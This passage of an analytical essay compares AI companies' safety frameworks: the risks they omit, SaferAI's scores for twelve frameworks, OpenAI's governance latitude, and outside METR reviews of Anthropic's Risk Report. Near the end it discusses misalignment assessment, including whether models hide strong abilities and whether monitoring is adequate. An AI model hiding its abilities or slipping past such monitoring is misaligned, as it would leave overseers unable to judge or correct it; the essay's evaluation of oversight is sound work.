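The same test helps sort the harms for which the main safety frameworks set no thresholds. Companies' other documents give a fair amount of attention to discrimination and privacy but little to job loss. The experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment at 46.9%, yet only three of the top 100 companies mention this risk. JPMorgan Chase, one of the three, says in its annual report that automation and AI "may lead to workforce displacement". Six companies mention overreliance, the wider category that includes emotional dependence. The experts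 gave overreliance a low severity score, which makes its case less clear, although many of them chose it as one of their three greatest concerns.

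## Whether a framework shows what a company prioritizes

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic is also working hard to bring about. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates AI companies, wrote a critical list of the company's choices, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. According to the list, Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and the company uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up its research. Anthropic names this risk partly because it expects to help create it, which is a good reason but doesn't show that the company puts preventing the harm first.

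If differences between frameworks show what companies put first, as the July paper argues, then a risk that a company names is a priority and one that it leaves out is neglected. Companies have reasonable answers to both inferences.

### Frameworks written for catastrophes

A company can reply that it wrote its framework for catastrophes and left out discrimination because another policy covers it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say something like this, and the argument is fairly convincing for discrimination. Biased hiring software can do a lot of damage and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

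The reply is weaker for harms that might meet the bar. The specialists in the MIT FutureTech survey thought concentrated power almost as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 as weapons and cyberattacks. Of the three main frameworks, only Anthropic's touches on it. The categories that companies do cover also have gaps. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, but its framework doesn't call for testing whether a model could help someone develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, as *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI could perhaps argue that explosives fail its requirement that a harm be new, but readers have to guess whether that is the reason.

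Readers have to guess why most companies leave certain risks out of their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for explaining their exclusions, and even OpenAI gives its criteria without showing how each excluded risk fails them. Cohere scores low but does give a reason that critics can dispute. It leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them methodologically immature.

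No company scores above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified, and nearly all score zero. A deliberate focus on catastrophes can't explain these low scores, because a company that cared only about catastrophes would presumably want to find new ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also finds that frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual images get less emphasis, although both are prominent problems. Companies chose which risks their frameworks cover, though they could say that these risks, too, belong in other policies. Domino and Weedon argue that treating AI risk as a technical problem favors technical fixes over questions of rights and remedies. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased model needs a way to complain,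 which even a strict capability threshold doesn't provide.

The July paper's argument is therefore stronger when a missing risk could meet the company's own definition of catastrophe. To judge how a company prioritizes smaller harms, a researcher has to look at what it does outside its framework.

### Work outside the frameworks

Companies do a lot of safety work that their frameworks don't require. In 2025, for example, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, fairness, false statements, deception and the identification of people, according to Coggins and colleagues. None of these is a Tracked Category in the company's Preparedness Framework.

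Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of his own. It included strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its priorities than a sentence in a policy, but they still need interpreting. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

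People can also disagree about what spending shows. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and a team designing the company's own chips. Amodei calls these ordinary business. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier, so in his view the spending on capabilities also serves safety.

The best defense of the July paper is that the results of work outside a framework often don't commit a company to any particular action. If OpenAI finds that a model is biased, its framework doesn't require it to add safeguards or delay the release. Another policy might, but a researcher would have to find the rule and check that it covers what the company must do after a bad result.

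### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is a useful test case because it has no threshold in any of the three main frameworks and no entry in OpenAI's compliance document. It is also missing from the thirteen subjects that Coggins and colleagues list from OpenAI's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, although that list includes bias and fairness. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a more regular way of checking for bias than for dependence in early 2025.

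That changed within the year. In September 2025 ABC News reported that OpenAI would introduce parental controls for ChatGPT after a teenager's suicide. In October OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which was about 1.2 million people out of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. A study Anthropic published in June had found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship.

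OpenAI has people responsible for addressing emotional dependence, who measure it, test for it and have built product features, such as parental controls, in response to at least some of the harm. But parental controls do nothing for a lonely adult, and neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets a test score for emotional dependence that would stop a release.

OpenAI's published October estimate also makes it harder to leave the risk out on the grounds that the company tracks only risks it can measure. The harm might still fail the requirements on severity and speed.

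OpenAI would have a fair objection if anyone called emotional dependence an orphan risk. It would be more accurate to say that the company works on this risk but has not promised what it will do if the results are bad.

### How firmly OpenAI's framework binds anyone

Naming a risk doesn't guarantee much effort either. Coggins and colleagues tested OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with affordance theory, a theory of how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder. Saeri, one of the team, also led the MIT FutureTech studies.

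The researchers sorted passages of the framework by how strongly they push people toward or away from an action. A "demand" can't be avoided, unlike a "request". A passage can also encourage, discourage, refuse, or merely allow something. They then considered what the wording means for the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository to see which ones it covers.

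They found that OpenAI's framework does not require evaluation of any of the 24 kinds of risk. They found requests for at least some evaluation of three kinds and for some research on another three. OpenAI is free to choose whether to evaluate the other eighteen, which include discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance.

These counts depend on how the list groups risks. OpenAI also has three Tracked Categories, but they don't match the repository's three kinds one to one. The repository puts biological and chemical weapons in the same kind as cyberattack, and puts AI self-improvement under two others, governance failure and dangerous capabilities. A list that separated cyberattack from weapons would produce a different total even if OpenAI's policy stayed the same. Any count of orphan risks could have the same problem.

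The second finding concerns models below the High threshold. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" ability ratings because they had no operational role in its preparedness work. Coggins and colleagues take this as encouragement to release models with Medium abilities. OpenAI had already released one such model, o1, which it rated Medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. "Permission" would be closer than "encouragement", which seems too strong because the dropped labels had not triggered anything.

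The third, more serious finding is that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without consulting the group. The board can reverse such a decision, but only if it chooses to step in. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities. To do so, it must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

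Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice for reducing risk. This is true, but hardly any company policy could meet their standard. They describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is also true of the policies of companies that keep every promise. OpenAI did follow the framework in August 2026, when it paused some training under the Critical rule. The analysis shows how much freedom the chief executive has, but outsiders need other evidence to learn how the company uses that freedom.

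### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, measures how much each company commits to in writing. Its 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall into four equally weighted groups. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Writing "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

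| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
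| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all companies combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

As the last row shows, a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score three times the median. Many of the low scores therefore can't be blamed on AI being a young industry.

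Risk analysis is the weakest area. It covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. Ten of the twelve companies score below 22%, and even combining their best commitments would bring the score to only 39%. The median for identifying risks is one point lower, but companies could improve more there by copying one another. Every company scores below 25% on defining the risk it will accept, and most rely on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

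Google DeepMind's scores suggest a weakness in judging companies by the risks they name. Google DeepMind is the only company that names all four dangers SaferAI looks for (cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), so a table that recorded only the names of risks would put it at the top. But SaferAI gives it 20% overall and 12% on governance, and points to its heavy use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

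A company can word its framework loosely and still care about safety. Amodei defends both Anthropic's rewritten policy and its separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and a company with that flexibility might do more than it promised. But vague documents are a worse guide to priorities, since readers can't tell what the company would do under pressure.

SaferAI's ranking scores Anthropic on a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings also depend on the evidence used. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

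SaferAI's researchers did not check whether companies keep their promises, but they mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version in August 2025.

Such checks are still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks the most detailed voluntary risk management now in use by organizations, but describes their effectiveness as uncertain. Most are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard outside audits.

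### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gives outsiders more to examine than most companies do. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. The report bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than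 the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the company's systems, so the review is a better test of Anthropic's reasoning than of its conduct. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next review, of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence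 could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust. Even when a company names a risk, sets a threshold and invites an outside reviewer, the public may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A company's efforts to reduce a risk can also fail without anyone noticing. Most companies with frameworks name biological weapons in them, and Amodei put Anthropic's biological filters on his list of costly steps. Yet a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The company then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

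The gap doesn't show that Anthropic cares little about biological weapons. Outsiders know about it because the company's policy commits it to publishing reports on the catastrophic risks it names. If a safeguard against emotional dependence had failed for eleven months, that policy would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone.
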